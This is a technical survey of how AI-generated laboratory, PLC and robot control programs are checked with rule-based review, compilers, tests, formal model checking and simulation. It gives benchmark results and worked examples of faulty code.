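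The researchers tested the check on 24 programs from five families of laboratory procedure. Eleven came from Opentrons' tutorials and its public library and were presumed correct. The other 13 each contained one deliberate rule violation. Two of the eleven, both tutorials on diluting a sample in steps, turned out to reuse tips wrongly too, so the researchers relabelled them as faulty. This left 15 faulty programs and nine correct ones.

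They compared three versions of the check. One searched the code for fixed patterns based on the rules, without a language model. Another used a model without the rules. The full version used both a model and the rules. The comparison used five models, including o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and the open-weight Nemotron-3 Ultra.

The results use the F1 score, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged programs that really are faulty, and *recall* is the share of faulty programs that the check flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

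```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
   = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)
```

A check that catches all 15 faulty programs and wrongly flags one correct program scores 30/31, or 0.97.

| Version | Faulty programs missed, of 15 | Correct programs flagged, of 9 | Adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 5 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Model alone | 0 | 3 to 8 | 0.79 to 0.91 |
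| Model with rules | 0 | 1 to 3 | 0.91 to 0.97 |

"Adjusted" means the scores use the corrected labels. With the original labels, the best result would be about 0.90, because the two faulty tutorials would count as false alarms.

Pattern matching missed four faults that could be found only by following the program's flow, such as a `transfer` that uses the default tip setting inside a loop. Without the rules, the models still found every fault, but GPT-4o also flagged eight of the nine correct programs, and a laboratory would soon start ignoring its warnings. With the rules, the models raised far fewer false alarms, and o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Nemotron each reached 0.97 with only one. Opus's was for a program that used explicit commands to pick up and drop a tip for each transfer, which is unusual but correct.

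In a separate test, Opus found all eight violations in three programs that each contained two or three. A check that stopped at the first violation would leave the others unrepaired.

The test is small, and the researchers report 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.88 to 1.00 for the full version. It also covers only violations of rules already on the list. It doesn't show how well the check would find an error nobody had thought of, or whether the plate is really where the program expects it. A laboratory can add its own rules without changing the software, and a fault that has already ruined an experiment is a good place to start. AEGIS also monitors the robot with a camera during the run.

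### SemaPLC's checklist and what it adds

*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar review for factory code. In this agent system, from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, a language model writes Structured Text for an existing project, and the code then goes through a specification review, a compiler and a test run. In the review, the model goes through a checklist written by the developers and either passes each item or proposes a specific change.

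| The checklist covers | A fault it could expose |
|---|---|
| Outputs that no line sets | An alarm that never comes on |
| Function blocks that must run in every scan | A timer that never advances |
| Boundaries and remaining branches | No instruction for a level of exactly 90% |
| Values kept from one scan to the next | The inlet valve that stays open |
| Actuators during alarms and interlocks | A mixer that runs with its lid open |
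| Mutually exclusive commands | Forward and reverse on together |
| Control based on a failed sensor | A heater that stays on when its sensor reads zero |
| Direction of fault and reset signals | A stop signal that disappears when a wire breaks |
| Bypassed start conditions | A guard signal set permanently to `TRUE` |

After the review and compilation, the system loads a test copy of the program, forces its inputs to chosen values and records the outputs. Any edit cancels all earlier passes, so the model can't rely on test results from a previous version. The model can repair the code up to twice per check. If the code still fails, the system reports the task as incomplete. It also compares the model's reported results with the log and counts a pass only if the log supports it.

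One task, based on a coking refinery, shows why the test run is useful. The program had to use a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2500 when the flow transmitter had failed. If both conditions held, the transmitter fault took priority. An older system, Agents4PLC, produced code that compiled but worked roughly like this:

```
IF TransmitterFault THEN Setpoint := 2500; END_IF;
IF LowFlow          THEN Setpoint := 500;  END_IF;
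```

When both conditions are true, the later line overwrites the earlier one. That could easily happen in a real plant, because a failed transmitter may read zero, which looks like low flow. SemaPLC's own first version compiled but had a different fault, using 2500 in both cases. The test run forced a low flow and recorded 2500 instead of 500, and the model then corrected the code.

Tu and colleagues tested SemaPLC with seven models on two sets of tasks. One set had 117 small, independent program units. A separate tool tried to prove required properties of each unit, and a program passed if the tool confirmed at least 80% of them. On average, 72.6% passed with SemaPLC, 63.9% with Agents4PLC, and 55.3% when the same models worked without SemaPLC's tools and instructions. Like the Opentrons tutorials, the tasks themselves needed checking, and engineers had to revise 53 of the 117 before the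 test because of wrong constants, contradictions and other defects.

The other set had 65 tasks in which the new code had to work within a larger project. The researchers ran each program in up to six scenarios, including some with sensor values outside their limits, and compared its outputs with a hidden reference program's. The score is the average percentage of output traces that matched exactly, and programs that didn't compile scored zero. SemaPLC averaged 52.2, against 31.4 for the best of three older systems. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, the lead was only 65.4 to 63.6, so stronger models may gain less from these checks.

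To see what each check contributed, the researchers added them one at a time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Checks in use | Programs that compiled | Behaviour score | Model requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 23.1 | 8.9 |
| Specification review | 70.8% | 30.3 | 14.6 |
| Review and compiler | 83.1% | 43.7 | 25.5 |
| Review, compiler and test run | 84.6% | 54.1 | 47.8 |

The checklist review added 7.2 points. The compiler added 13.4, partly because repaired programs could then run and be scored. The test run added 10.4, mainly because more programs ran and produced outputs to score. The share of output comparisons that failed because a program wasn't built or didn't run fell from 19.7% to 3.3%, but the share of recorded outputs with correct values also fell slightly, from about 72% to 69%. These results come from one model with the checks added in one order, and the researchers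 did not measure how much scores vary between runs.

Even with every check in use, 24.4% of the output comparisons showed a wrong value. Most of these errors (17.3% of all comparisons) occurred when an input was outside its limits. A task could have several such scenarios, so the split doesn't prove that models handle abnormal conditions worse than normal ones, but reviewers have reason to check how the code responds to out-of-limit inputs.

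The evidence is weakest for alarms and timers. The behaviour score excluded outputs whose names marked them as alarms or faults. In a separate analysis of SemaPLC's programs, the proof tool could neither prove nor disprove any of the 174 properties of programs with timers. The scenarios in SemaPLC's own test run are also based on the model's interpretation of the request, so they can repeat any mistakes in that interpretation.

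*PLCWorld* independently tested an adapted version of SemaPLC, with GPT-5.5 as the model. SemaPLC beat direct generation in only two of six groups of tasks. On medium-difficulty tasks that involved moving workpieces, it succeeded in 95% of cases, compared with 85% for direct generation, and broke no safety constraints. On hard tasks of the same type, where separate jobs share equipment, it succeeded in 10% of cases, compared with 29% for direct generation, and broke safety constraints slightly more often. The adaptation and its limits on repairs may have hurt SemaPLC's performance, but a factory installing SemaPLC will also have to adapt it.

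## What compiling, testing and formal proof show about a control program

Compiling, passing tests and passing a formal proof each show something different about a PLC program. The program that overflowed the tank compiles, and it gives the right outputs in any test that ends before the tank is full. A proof tool would find the fault, provided someone had specified that the inlet valve must be closed whenever the tank is full.

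| Check | What a pass establishes | An error that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The program builds in this dialect | The valve that stays open |
| Tests | The outputs were right for the inputs tested | A fault that needs a different sequence of inputs |
| Formal proof | A written property holds for every sequence of inputs, in a mathematical model of the program | A breach of a requirement that nobody wrote down |

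### How many programs that compile also work

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* uses a benchmark called CycleBench to measure the difference between the first two rows. Each of its 301 tasks has a written requirement, a list of inputs and outputs, a hidden reference program and at least one scenario, which is a sequence of inputs for successive scans. The test software runs the generated program and the reference program on the same inputs and compares every output after every scan, and the generated program fails the task if even one value is wrong.

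Eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.5, attempted every task both directly and through simplified versions of three older systems for writing PLC code. Of the 9,632 results, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% passed when run, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled failed when run.

The gap grows with the length of the program. These figures are for direct generation:

| Length of the reference program | Compiled | Passed when run | Share of compiled programs that failed |
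|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 lines | 90.8% | 87.2% | 4% |
| 21 to 40 lines | 88.6% | 80.4% | 9% |
| 41 to 80 lines | 72.9% | 54.6% | 25% |
| More than 80 lines | 72.7% | 48.6% | 33% |

Successful compilation provides the least information about long programs, which are also the hardest to check by reading. The longest reference program in the benchmark has only 170 lines, and many factory programs are much longer.

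Sending compiler errors back to the model can make compilation an even weaker sign that a program works. With a simplified version of LLM4PLC, an early system that does this, 90.5% of programs compiled, compared with 84.9% for direct generation. But the share that passed when run was almost the same, at 74.4% compared with 74.6%. The simplified version also used different prompts, so the feedback may not be the only reason for these results.

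A reviewer sorted 157 cases in which a directly generated program compiled and ran but gave wrong outputs. The largest groups were wrongly updated outputs (43), arithmetic or boundary errors (35), and errors in timing or in the order of calls (25).

### A shift register that ends with the right answer

In one of the failures, GPT-4o had to program a shift register, a row of bits that all move along one place when a signal arrives. A factory might use one to track parts on a conveyor, with one bit for each position. On each signal, the new value `D0` goes into `Q0`, and the old values of `Q0`, `Q1` and `Q2` move into `Q1`, `Q2` and `Q3`. GPT-4o assigned the bits in this order:

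```
Q0 := D0;
Q1 := Q0;
Q2 := Q1;
Q3 := Q2;
```

Each line copies a value that the line above it has just changed. The reference program starts at the other end:

```
Q3 := Q2;
Q2 := Q1;
Q1 := Q0;
Q0 := D0;
```

Suppose all four bits are 1 and the new value is 0. Written in the order `Q0` to `Q3`, the bits change like this:

| After | GPT-4o's program | Reference program |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1111 | 1111 |
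| Line 1 | 0111 | 1111 |
| Line 2 | 0011 | 1111 |
| Line 3 | 0001 | 1111 |
| Line 4 | 0000 | 0111 |

On the conveyor, the faulty program would lose track of three parts. In the benchmark's scenario, this shift happens in scan 12 and the bits hold their values in scan 13. A reset in scan 14 then sets all the bits to 0 in both programs, so a test that compares only the final outputs would pass the faulty program.

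In 144 of the 157 failures, the program's outputs matched the reference again later in the same scenario. Checking only the final scan would have missed 98 failures. Checking the first scan, the last scan and every fifth scan would have missed 34, or between 19 and 44 if the checks had started at a different scan.

Some of these temporary errors would do no harm. One program called a timer before updating the timer's input, so a light came on one scan late. CycleBench counts that as a failure like any other. An engineer with the full trace can decide that the delay doesn't matter, but a test that skips scans may never show it.

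Even a full comparison tests only the inputs in the scenarios, and the median task has a single scenario of 15 scans. Two PLC engineers reviewed the tasks, yet one reference program loops forever on an input that is not in its scenario.

### What repair and self-tests add

The same researchers built CycleGen to produce better programs without access to the hidden references. The model first writes tests from the requirement. It then writes five programs in a separate context that doesn't include the tests. Any program the compiler rejects gets one repair attempt. CycleGen runs the tests on the remaining programs and returns the one with the best results.

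| Method, average of eight models | Passed when run | Tokens (units of text) per task |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 74.6% | 1,929 |
| Five programs, taking the first that the compiler accepts | 79.9% | 9,740 |
| Five programs with compiler repair | 81.7% | 11,922 |
| Five programs with repair and self-tests | 83.3% | 18,197 |

More than half of the gain came from having five attempts. The self-tests added 1.6 points to the repaired programs. Going from five programs to eight used 38.8% more tokens and solved slightly fewer tasks. The larger sets contained a correct program more often, but the tests did not identify it.

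The tests were often wrong. The researchers ran tests for 24 of the tasks on the correct reference programs. Of the 138 sets of tests that ran reliably, only 75 fully accepted the reference program. When a program fails a test that a model wrote, someone should check the test against the requirement before the model changes the code.

### From a property to a counterexample

*Formal verification* checks a program mathematically for all possible inputs. It needs a *property*, a precise statement that must always be true, and a mathematical model of how each scan changes the program's variables. A tool called a *model checker* (unrelated to language models) searches for inputs that make the property false and returns any it finds as a *counterexample*.

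Suppose a vessel has two inlet valves for chemicals that must never flow at the same time. Three buttons control them, and a language model writes:

```
IF OpenA AND NOT OpenB THEN ValveA := TRUE; END_IF;
IF OpenB AND NOT OpenA THEN ValveB := TRUE; END_IF;
IF CloseBoth THEN ValveA := FALSE; ValveB := FALSE; END_IF;
```

The code blocks each command while the opposite request is on, like the earlier interlock for the motor's forward and reverse outputs. The program passes the obvious test of pressing both open buttons together, because neither valve opens.

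The property is `NOT (ValveA AND ValveB)`. Two valves can be in four combined states, and three buttons have eight combinations, so a person can follow the whole search:

1. Both valves start closed. The eight button combinations lead to three states: both closed, only A open, or only B open. The property holds in all three.
2. From the state with only A open, pressing `OpenB` alone opens valve B as well. The property is now false.

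| Scan | Button pressed | Valve A | Valve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `OpenA` | Open | Closed |
| 2 | `OpenB` | Open | Open |

This table is the counterexample. The pattern worked for the motor because each motor output switches off when its request ends, while these valves stay open after the operator releases the button. Each line should therefore check the other valve:

```
IF OpenA AND NOT ValveB THEN ValveA := TRUE; END_IF;
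IF OpenB AND NOT ValveA THEN ValveB := TRUE; END_IF;
```

A new search reaches only the three permitted states. All 24 combinations of a state and a set of buttons lead back to one of these states, so the property holds however long the program runs.

Real programs have too many states to list in this way. A timer's counter can take 32,768 values, so eight timers alone have about 1.3 × 10³⁶ combinations. Many tools therefore turn the scan into a logical formula and use a solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true.

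### Bounded checking and k-induction

Researchers in Manchester and the Brazilian state of Amazonas have adapted a general model checker, ESBMC, to PLC programs. The user writes each property in a short file. For the two valves, it would contain:

```
- kind: mutual_exclusion
  variables: [ValveA, ValveB]
```

In *bounded model checking*, the tool joins *k* copies of the scan into one formula, with any inputs allowed in each copy, and a solver looks for inputs that break the property. It finds the counterexample for the faulty valve program at *k* = 2. It finds none for the corrected program, but that result covers only the first *k* scans, which is two seconds of operation for 200 scans of 10 milliseconds each.

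Checks that cover more scans quickly become slow when a program uses timers. *ESBMC-PLC*, the newest paper in the series, reports that checking a two-second deadline took 32 seconds when every scan lasted exactly 10 milliseconds. When scans could last from 10 to 30 milliseconds, the check had covered only nine scans after five minutes.

A method called *k-induction* can cover every future scan. It has two parts:

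1. **Base case.** The property holds for the first *k* scans after the program starts.
2. **Inductive step.** From any state whatever, if the property has held for *k* scans in a row, it also holds after the next one.

The proof for the corrected valve program needs only *k* = 1. If valve A is open, the second line can't open B. If B is open, the first line can't open A. If both are closed, the first line may open A, and the second line then leaves B closed. So no scan can turn a permitted state into a forbidden one.

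The inductive step can fail even when the program is correct, because it also starts from states the program never reaches. Suppose two counters count the same parts, and each switches on an output at ten. Their counts are always equal when the program runs, but the inductive step may start with one counter at eight and the other at nine, and the next part then switches on only one output. The tool returns "unknown" unless the user adds the fact that the counts are always equal. PLCverif, a verification tool developed at CERN, proved such programs correct with a method that works out which states the program can reach.

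In a test on 241 variants of small ladder logic programs, ESBMC-PLC proved 127 safe and found violations in 90. It rejected 17 that used features it doesn't support, and the other seven passed only if the tool ignored an arithmetic overflow. None of its verdicts contradicted the benchmark's current answers. But the tool's developers wrote 217 of the variants, and it accepted only 28% of 413 ladder programs from public repositories.

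Language models mostly write Structured Text, for which ESBMC is less effective at proofs. *ESBMC-PLC+* describes a route that converts Structured Text to C with the open-source compiler MATIEC. When the researchers sent the benchmark programs through MATIEC in a similar way, ESBMC still found 82 of 83 violations, but it proved only two of the 128 programs that it had found safe as ladder diagrams. Adding facts about MATIEC's internal variables by hand recovered most of the proofs. PLCverif reads Siemens' version of Structured Text, and it proved all 124 safe programs in its part of the comparison. ESBMC can therefore provide useful counterexamples for generated Structured Text, but an "unknown" result does not indicate whether a program is safe.

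### Sending counterexamples back to the model

A counterexample should be more useful than a compiler error for repairing a program, because it gives the exact inputs that lead to the wrong behaviour, whereas a compiler error points to a line that won't build.

*LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system in which a language model drafts a design and then writes Structured Text. A syntax checker and the model checker nuXmv examine the results, and any errors go back to the language model for another attempt. An engineer can also supply corrections. The full system raised the success rate from 47% to 72%, and experts' average rating of the code rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. These gains also reflect better prompts and additional training of the models, so they don't show how much the model checker contributed.

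In *Agents4PLC*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) criticised LLM4PLC for checking properties on the design. A proof about a design applies to the code only if the code follows that design. In their own system, one agent writes the code, a compiler and PLCverif check it, and a debugging agent receives any failures. On a set of 23 tasks, the system with GPT-4o passed 50% of the easy tasks and 28.6% of the medium ones.

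*AutoPLC* (2024) reports a pass rate of 78% on 23 tasks from the same benchmark. AutoPLC uses a vendor's compiler errors to repair its programs, without feedback from proofs. The systems differ in other ways, but this result suggests that better knowledge of the vendor's dialect can matter as much as counterexamples. CycleBench doesn't test this, because its versions of LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC left out the formal verification.

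### Wrong, missing and empty properties

A formal proof shows only that a program satisfies the stated property, and that property can be wrong. *ESBMC-PLC+* includes an example program that runs motor A for two seconds and then switches to motor B. One property forbids the two motors from running together, and another forbids B from running without A, so together they forbid B from ever running. The tool found a violation, which the paper presents as a real safety defect in the program. The written reason for the properties was that B must not run before A has finished starting up, but neither property expresses that.

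The main example in *ESBMC-PLC* is a controller for a stairwell light. When someone walks past, a motion sensor switches the light on, and a timer keeps it on for 20 seconds. An initial property required the light to be off unless the sensor detected motion or someone had switched the light on with a button. In the counterexample, the light is still on one scan after the motion ended, as it should be while the timer is running.

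The same controller has a real fault that this property doesn't reveal. The buttons should switch the light on and off, but in Structured Text the logic would look like this:

```
IF ButtonPressed AND NOT LightOn THEN LightOn := TRUE;  END_IF;
IF ButtonPressed AND LightOn     THEN LightOn := FALSE; END_IF;
```

When the light is off, the first line sets `LightOn` to `TRUE` and the second sets it back to `FALSE`, so the button can never turn the light on. The tool warned that both changes could happen in one scan, but the property still allowed this because it restricts when the light may be on, and a light that stays off can't violate it.

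A program that does nothing satisfies many safety properties. If neither inlet valve ever opens, the two are never open together. Each "never" property therefore needs a second property requiring that the useful action be possible, such as "valve A can open". ESBMC-PLC also checks whether the condition in a property can ever occur. For example, a program that can never raise an alarm trivially satisfies the property that the heater is off during an alarm. Two of the 207 properties the researchers checked had conditions that could never occur.

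Missing properties are harder to notice. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) measured this in *K-ESBMC* by planting small faults, such as a reversed contact or the wrong kind of timer, in two of the benchmark programs. Forty of the 60 changes altered the program's behaviour, but the properties supplied with the programs caught only 11 of those. On another set of programs, properties written specifically to test each feature caught 32 of 73 changes.

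An engineer can use the same technique on a generated program. Deleting `NOT ValveA` from the corrected valve code should make the proof fail. If the proof still succeeds, no property covers that interlock.

### When one model writes both the program and the property

Agents4PLC has a language model write the properties if the user supplies none. Like the tests a model writes for its own code, these properties can repeat a misunderstanding in the program, and the proof will then succeed even though the program is wrong. Having the model write the properties in a new conversation may not help. CycleGen kept test-writing separate from coding, and nearly half of the test sets still rejected a correct program.

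The best reply to this objection is that properties are short enough for a plant engineer to judge without reading the program, as with `NOT (ValveA AND ValveB)`. The engineer can also list the hazards and write a property for each before the model produces any code. A model can help translate these properties into the tool's notation, but someone should try the result on a few states it ought to accept and a few it ought to reject. Two such states would have exposed the motor mistake, because the normal state with A stopped and B running violates the second property.

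### When the translator is wrong

A model checker examines a translation of the PLC program, so its proof may not apply to the original program if the translation leaves something out. Dantas and colleagues tested an earlier version of their tool for such errors. They built K-ESBMC, a formal definition of the ladder language that can also run programs, and checked its timers and counters scan by scan against the code that runs on OpenPLC, an open-source controller. They then compared K-ESBMC's results with the tool's verdicts on 13 programs.

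The two agreed on ten. All three disagreements involved timers, and in each case OpenPLC's behaviour matched K-ESBMC.

| Program | How the tool treated timers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stairwell light | Skipped the timer, so the light never came on | Declared a false property true |
| Traffic light (two versions) | Let the timers' outputs take any value | Reported green lights in both directions, which can't happen |

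The stairwell property was itself a mistake, but the tool should still have found the counterexample. Missing a counterexample could make a dangerous program look safe. The traffic-light error is less dangerous when an engineer reads the counterexample, because the engineer can see that it is impossible. In an automatic repair loop, however, a language model might change a correct program to remove the false alarm.

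The newer version of ESBMC-PLC includes the timers and rejects most programs that it can't translate exactly, but it still drops at least one kind of jump instruction without warning. It can also compare one scan of its translation with the C code from MATIEC for every possible input. The two matched for all 104 programs from public repositories on which this check could run. The check can't test how a timer behaves over time, because it covers only one scan, and it would miss a mistake shared by MATIEC and ESBMC-PLC. PLCverif provides some independent support, because it gave the same result as ESBMC-PLC on all 207 benchmark programs run through both.

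Proofs about response time also depend on how long the scans last. The researchers proved that one timer program would respond within 50 milliseconds if scans took 10 milliseconds. When they made a single scan last 40 milliseconds, the response took 80 milliseconds. An engineer who relies on such a proof needs to measure the longest scan on the actual controller, including when it is busy with network traffic.

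The proof about the two valves covers only the commands the PLC sends. Suppose an operator presses `CloseBoth` and then `OpenB`. The corrected program can command valve B to open one scan after it commands valve A to close. If valve A takes two seconds to close, both chemicals flow into the vessel during that time, even though the property holds in every scan. A closed-loop test like those in *PLCWorld* can reveal this if the simulated valve closes as slowly as the real one.

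## Running the code against a simulated machine

A simulator models some of the equipment that a proof about the PLC's commands leaves out, but how much varies widely. Anyone told that a program "passed in simulation" should first ask what the simulation contained.

### Three kinds of simulator

The simplest simulators only accept or reject commands. Opentrons' simulator mostly works this way. It runs the program, checks each call against the robot's rules and lists the resulting steps. It stops at a call that the language model invented, but it accepts the PCR program that reuses a pipette tip.

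A second kind of simulator models shapes and movements. It contains the arm, the bench and the objects on it, and it reports collisions and any positions the arm can't reach. The program that carried the rack into the balance would fail in this simulator.

A closed-loop simulation also feeds back sensor readings that depend on the program's commands. CycleBench instead uses inputs that are fixed in advance.

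| Error | Accepts or rejects commands | Models movement and collision | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a function that doesn't exist | Reveals it if the line runs | Reveals it if the line runs | Reveals it if the line runs |
| Rack carried into the balance | Misses | Reveals | Reveals if the model includes the balance |
| Lift rises before the gripper has closed | Misses | Misses if every command finishes at once | Reveals if the simulated gripper is slow enough |
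| Tip reused between samples | Misses | Misses | Misses unless the model tracks contamination |

Simulation can reveal faults that checks on a program's text miss. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes one such fault, found in RobotStudio, the simulator for ABB's industrial robots. A generated program compiled and moved the robot to positions it could reach, but the suction gripper failed to release the workpiece correctly. The example comes from a single task, so it shows that such errors occur but not how often.

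### PRISM: a virtual copy of a laboratory

*PRISM* uses a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of a particular installation, to test programs for a laboratory with several robots. An arm carries plates between an OT-2, a sealer, a peeler, a plate reader and a thermocycler, which heats and cools samples for PCR. The researchers, from Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago, started with 3D models of the instruments and added surfaces that register contact, and joints at positions measured on the real machines. They kept the software that coordinates the laboratory and changed only the modules that connect it to the instruments.

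The digital twin stops the program at any unexpected collision. It also checks that a plate is present when the arm reaches for it and that the arm can make the requested movement. The language model receives an error message naming the objects involved so it can repair the code.

Six models each translated the same PCR plan into instrument commands. GPT-5's program was correct on the first attempt. The other five programs all tried to put a plate into the closed thermocycler and later into the closed plate reader. Four of them included the command to open each device but placed it after the plate's arrival, so a reviewer who only searched for "open" would have missed the error.

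Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed the code for both devices after one error message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed it only for the device named in the message, so the next simulated run failed at the other one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite needed three runs, and its program then passed every check even though it didn't peel the seal off the plate before the measurement. The simulated machine doesn't model liquids, chemistry or biology, so leaving the seal on caused no error, and a researcher had to point out the missing step.

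The researchers also tried replacing the simulator with self-review. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a faulty plan that left two plates in the plate reader at once. The model moved one plate to fix the conflict, but this blocked another location, so it fixed that as well. It then declared the program ready, but the program still put plates into closed devices and turned some of them the wrong way.

One generated PCR program then ran on the real equipment, and its results were consistent with those of a scientist doing the same test by hand. The other procedure, a method for staining cells, ran only in simulation.

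### What simulation checked before two drives on Mars

A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, so nobody can steer one live. Human planners normally choose a series of waypoints, where the rover starts new instructions, and send the whole plan at once. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had Claude choose the waypoints for the Perseverance rover from orbital images and slope data. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

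Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a digital twin of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says this was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which was made for Mars rovers, and the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

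The engineers also made minor changes to the plans. Ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers split that part of the route into shorter segments. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers. Spirit, an earlier rover, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

Neither account mentions an error that the simulation caught, so the drives are better evidence about the procedure, in which people with better images reviewed the plan, than about how much simulation adds. Perseverance also has its own system for steering around obstacles between waypoints, which a laboratory arm usually lacks.

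### PLCWorld: letting the plant answer

*PLCWorld* tests Structured Text programs in a closed loop. Each scan follows three equations:

```
(C[t+1], Y[t]) = Exec(C[t], X[t]; Δt)
P[t+1]         = F(P[t], Y[t], θ[t], Δt)
X[t+1]         = H(P[t+1], θ[t+1])
```

First, the PLC runs the program on the current inputs X and the values C it kept from the last scan, producing the outputs Y and new kept values. Next, the plant's state P changes in response to those outputs over the scan time Δt. This change also depends on the conditions θ, which include how fast each device responds. Finally, the sensors turn the new state into the inputs for the next scan.

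These equations show how the benchmark exposes the fault in the gripper program that uses a fixed wait. Suppose the program starts the lift 0.15 seconds after the command to close. If the simulated gripper closes in 0.12 seconds, it lifts the part. If it takes 0.18 seconds, P still records an open gripper when the lift starts, and the part stays behind. One of the benchmark's easy tasks permits any closing time from 0.10 to 0.20 seconds, so a single test with a fast gripper would miss the fault.

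The benchmark has 100 tasks, half about moving devices and half about handling workpieces. Easy tasks involve one basic function, and medium tasks require several functions of one job to work together. In hard tasks, independent jobs share equipment, such as a table that carries products between assembly, inspection and rework. Each program runs under every condition registered for its task, for a total of 473 task-condition pairs.

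The researchers tested the judging software on programs whose results they knew. A correct program for each task succeeded under every condition. They also wrote 542 faulty programs, and each one triggered the rule it was meant to break under at least one condition.

### Three scores from the same cases

Six models wrote three programs for each task, which gives 1,419 cases per model. A *case* is one program running under one condition. Before the simulation, a basic check accepts or rejects each program's structure, instructions and declared inputs and outputs. The benchmark then reports three scores:

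```
success rate          = cases that complete the task / all cases
safety violation rate = cases that break a safety constraint / cases that run
Execution Gap         = accepted cases with a failure or violation / accepted cases
```

For GPT-5.5, the check accepted programs covering 1,393 cases, and all of those cases ran:

| | No violation seen | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 873 | 16 |
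| Task not completed | 289 | 215 |

The success rate is (873 + 16) / 1,419, or 62.7%. The safety violation rate is (16 + 215) / 1,393, or 16.6%. The Execution Gap, the share of accepted cases that went wrong in the plant, is (16 + 289 + 215) / 1,393, or 37.3%. Safety is scored separately because a test that checked only whether the job was finished would pass the 16 unsafe cases in the top right.

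A low Execution Gap can be misleading when the check rejects many programs. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a gap of 30.7%, but only 82% of its cases passed the check, compared with 98% for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of easy cases, 84.09% of medium cases and 24.51% of hard cases. All the models did badly on the hard tasks:

| Model | Moving devices: success | Moving devices: violations | Handling workpieces: success | Handling workpieces: violations |
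|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 65.1% | 27.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.8% | 63.0% | 22.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.9% | 75.0% | 17.2% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 72.5% | 4.4% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0% | 50.0% | 1.6% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 37.5% | 0% | 57.1% |

The violation columns count only cases that ran, which makes a model look better if its programs rarely run. GPT-4o has a low figure for moving devices, but only 219 of its 1,419 cases passed the check.

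Besides shared equipment, the larger number of signals in hard tasks may contribute to the fall. Hard tasks about moving devices average 128 inputs and outputs, compared with about nine in the easy ones. Slowness explains little of the fall, since doubling the time allowed raised no model's success rate by more than 1.4 percentage points.

### Four workflows that check their own programs

*PLCWorld* also tested adapted versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC, all with GPT-5.5 as the model.

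| Method | Success, all cases | Hard tasks, moving devices | Hard tasks, handling workpieces | Median tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone, one run | 61.1% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 11,510 |
| AutoPLC | 63.0% | 12.5% | 31.2% | 30,960 |
| LLM4PLC | 57.9% | 0% | 23.8% | 48,280 |
| SemaPLC | 55.4% | 12.5% | 9.8% | 523,880 |
| Agents4PLC | 52.9% | 0% | 16.4% | 73,110 |

None of the workflows consistently improved results, and none had an overall success rate clearly different from that of the matching direct run. On the 18 tasks where the researchers measured token use, the workflows used 3 to 46 times as many tokens as the direct runs.

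The internal checks often passed programs that later failed. A commercial compiler accepted 94 of AutoPLC's 100 final programs, but when those programs ran, 40% of cases ended in a failure or a violation. Agents4PLC's completed proofs looked more reliable. The verified programs succeeded without a violation in 37 of 40 cases, though their tasks may have been easier. However, the proof tool verified the properties for only 11 tasks and ran out of time on 69.

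All three of those failures came from one program, for a gripper that had to release a part onto a receiver. The input `X22` becomes `TRUE` when the receiver has the part. GPT-5.5 took it to mean that the receiver was ready, so the program worked roughly like this:

```
GripperOpen := Start AND X22;     // waits for a part it has not released
```

The generated properties contained the same misreading and required `X22` to be `TRUE` before the gripper opened. The proof succeeded because the tool let `X22` take any value at any time, including values that the real receiver could never produce. In the closed loop, `X22` could not become `TRUE` until the gripper opened, so the gripper stayed closed. The machine did nothing unsafe in 1,600 scans, but it also did no useful work.

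### What an agent can do with a simulator

The six models in the direct test had one turn, no tools and no chance to see their programs run. The four workflows could revise their programs but did not receive the results from the simulated plant. The figures therefore measure how often programs fail before anyone tests them in a plant. No published study appears to have tested how a current coding agent would do on *PLCWorld* if it could run the simulated plant, read the trace and try again.

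In *RESET*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 5.5 practise eight robot-arm tasks in simulation, including stacking cups and putting an object in a drawer. For each task, they recorded one successful performance by a real two-armed robot and rebuilt the scene in a simulator. Claude ran its program there, studied the failures and revised the code. The finished program then ran on the robot without a language model.

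First drafts succeeded in 27% of new simulated layouts on average, and never on the four hardest tasks. After practice, the average rose to 97%. These tasks differ greatly from coordinating jobs on a production line, but the improvement is a reason not to treat PLCWorld's 24.51% as a limit on what agents can do.

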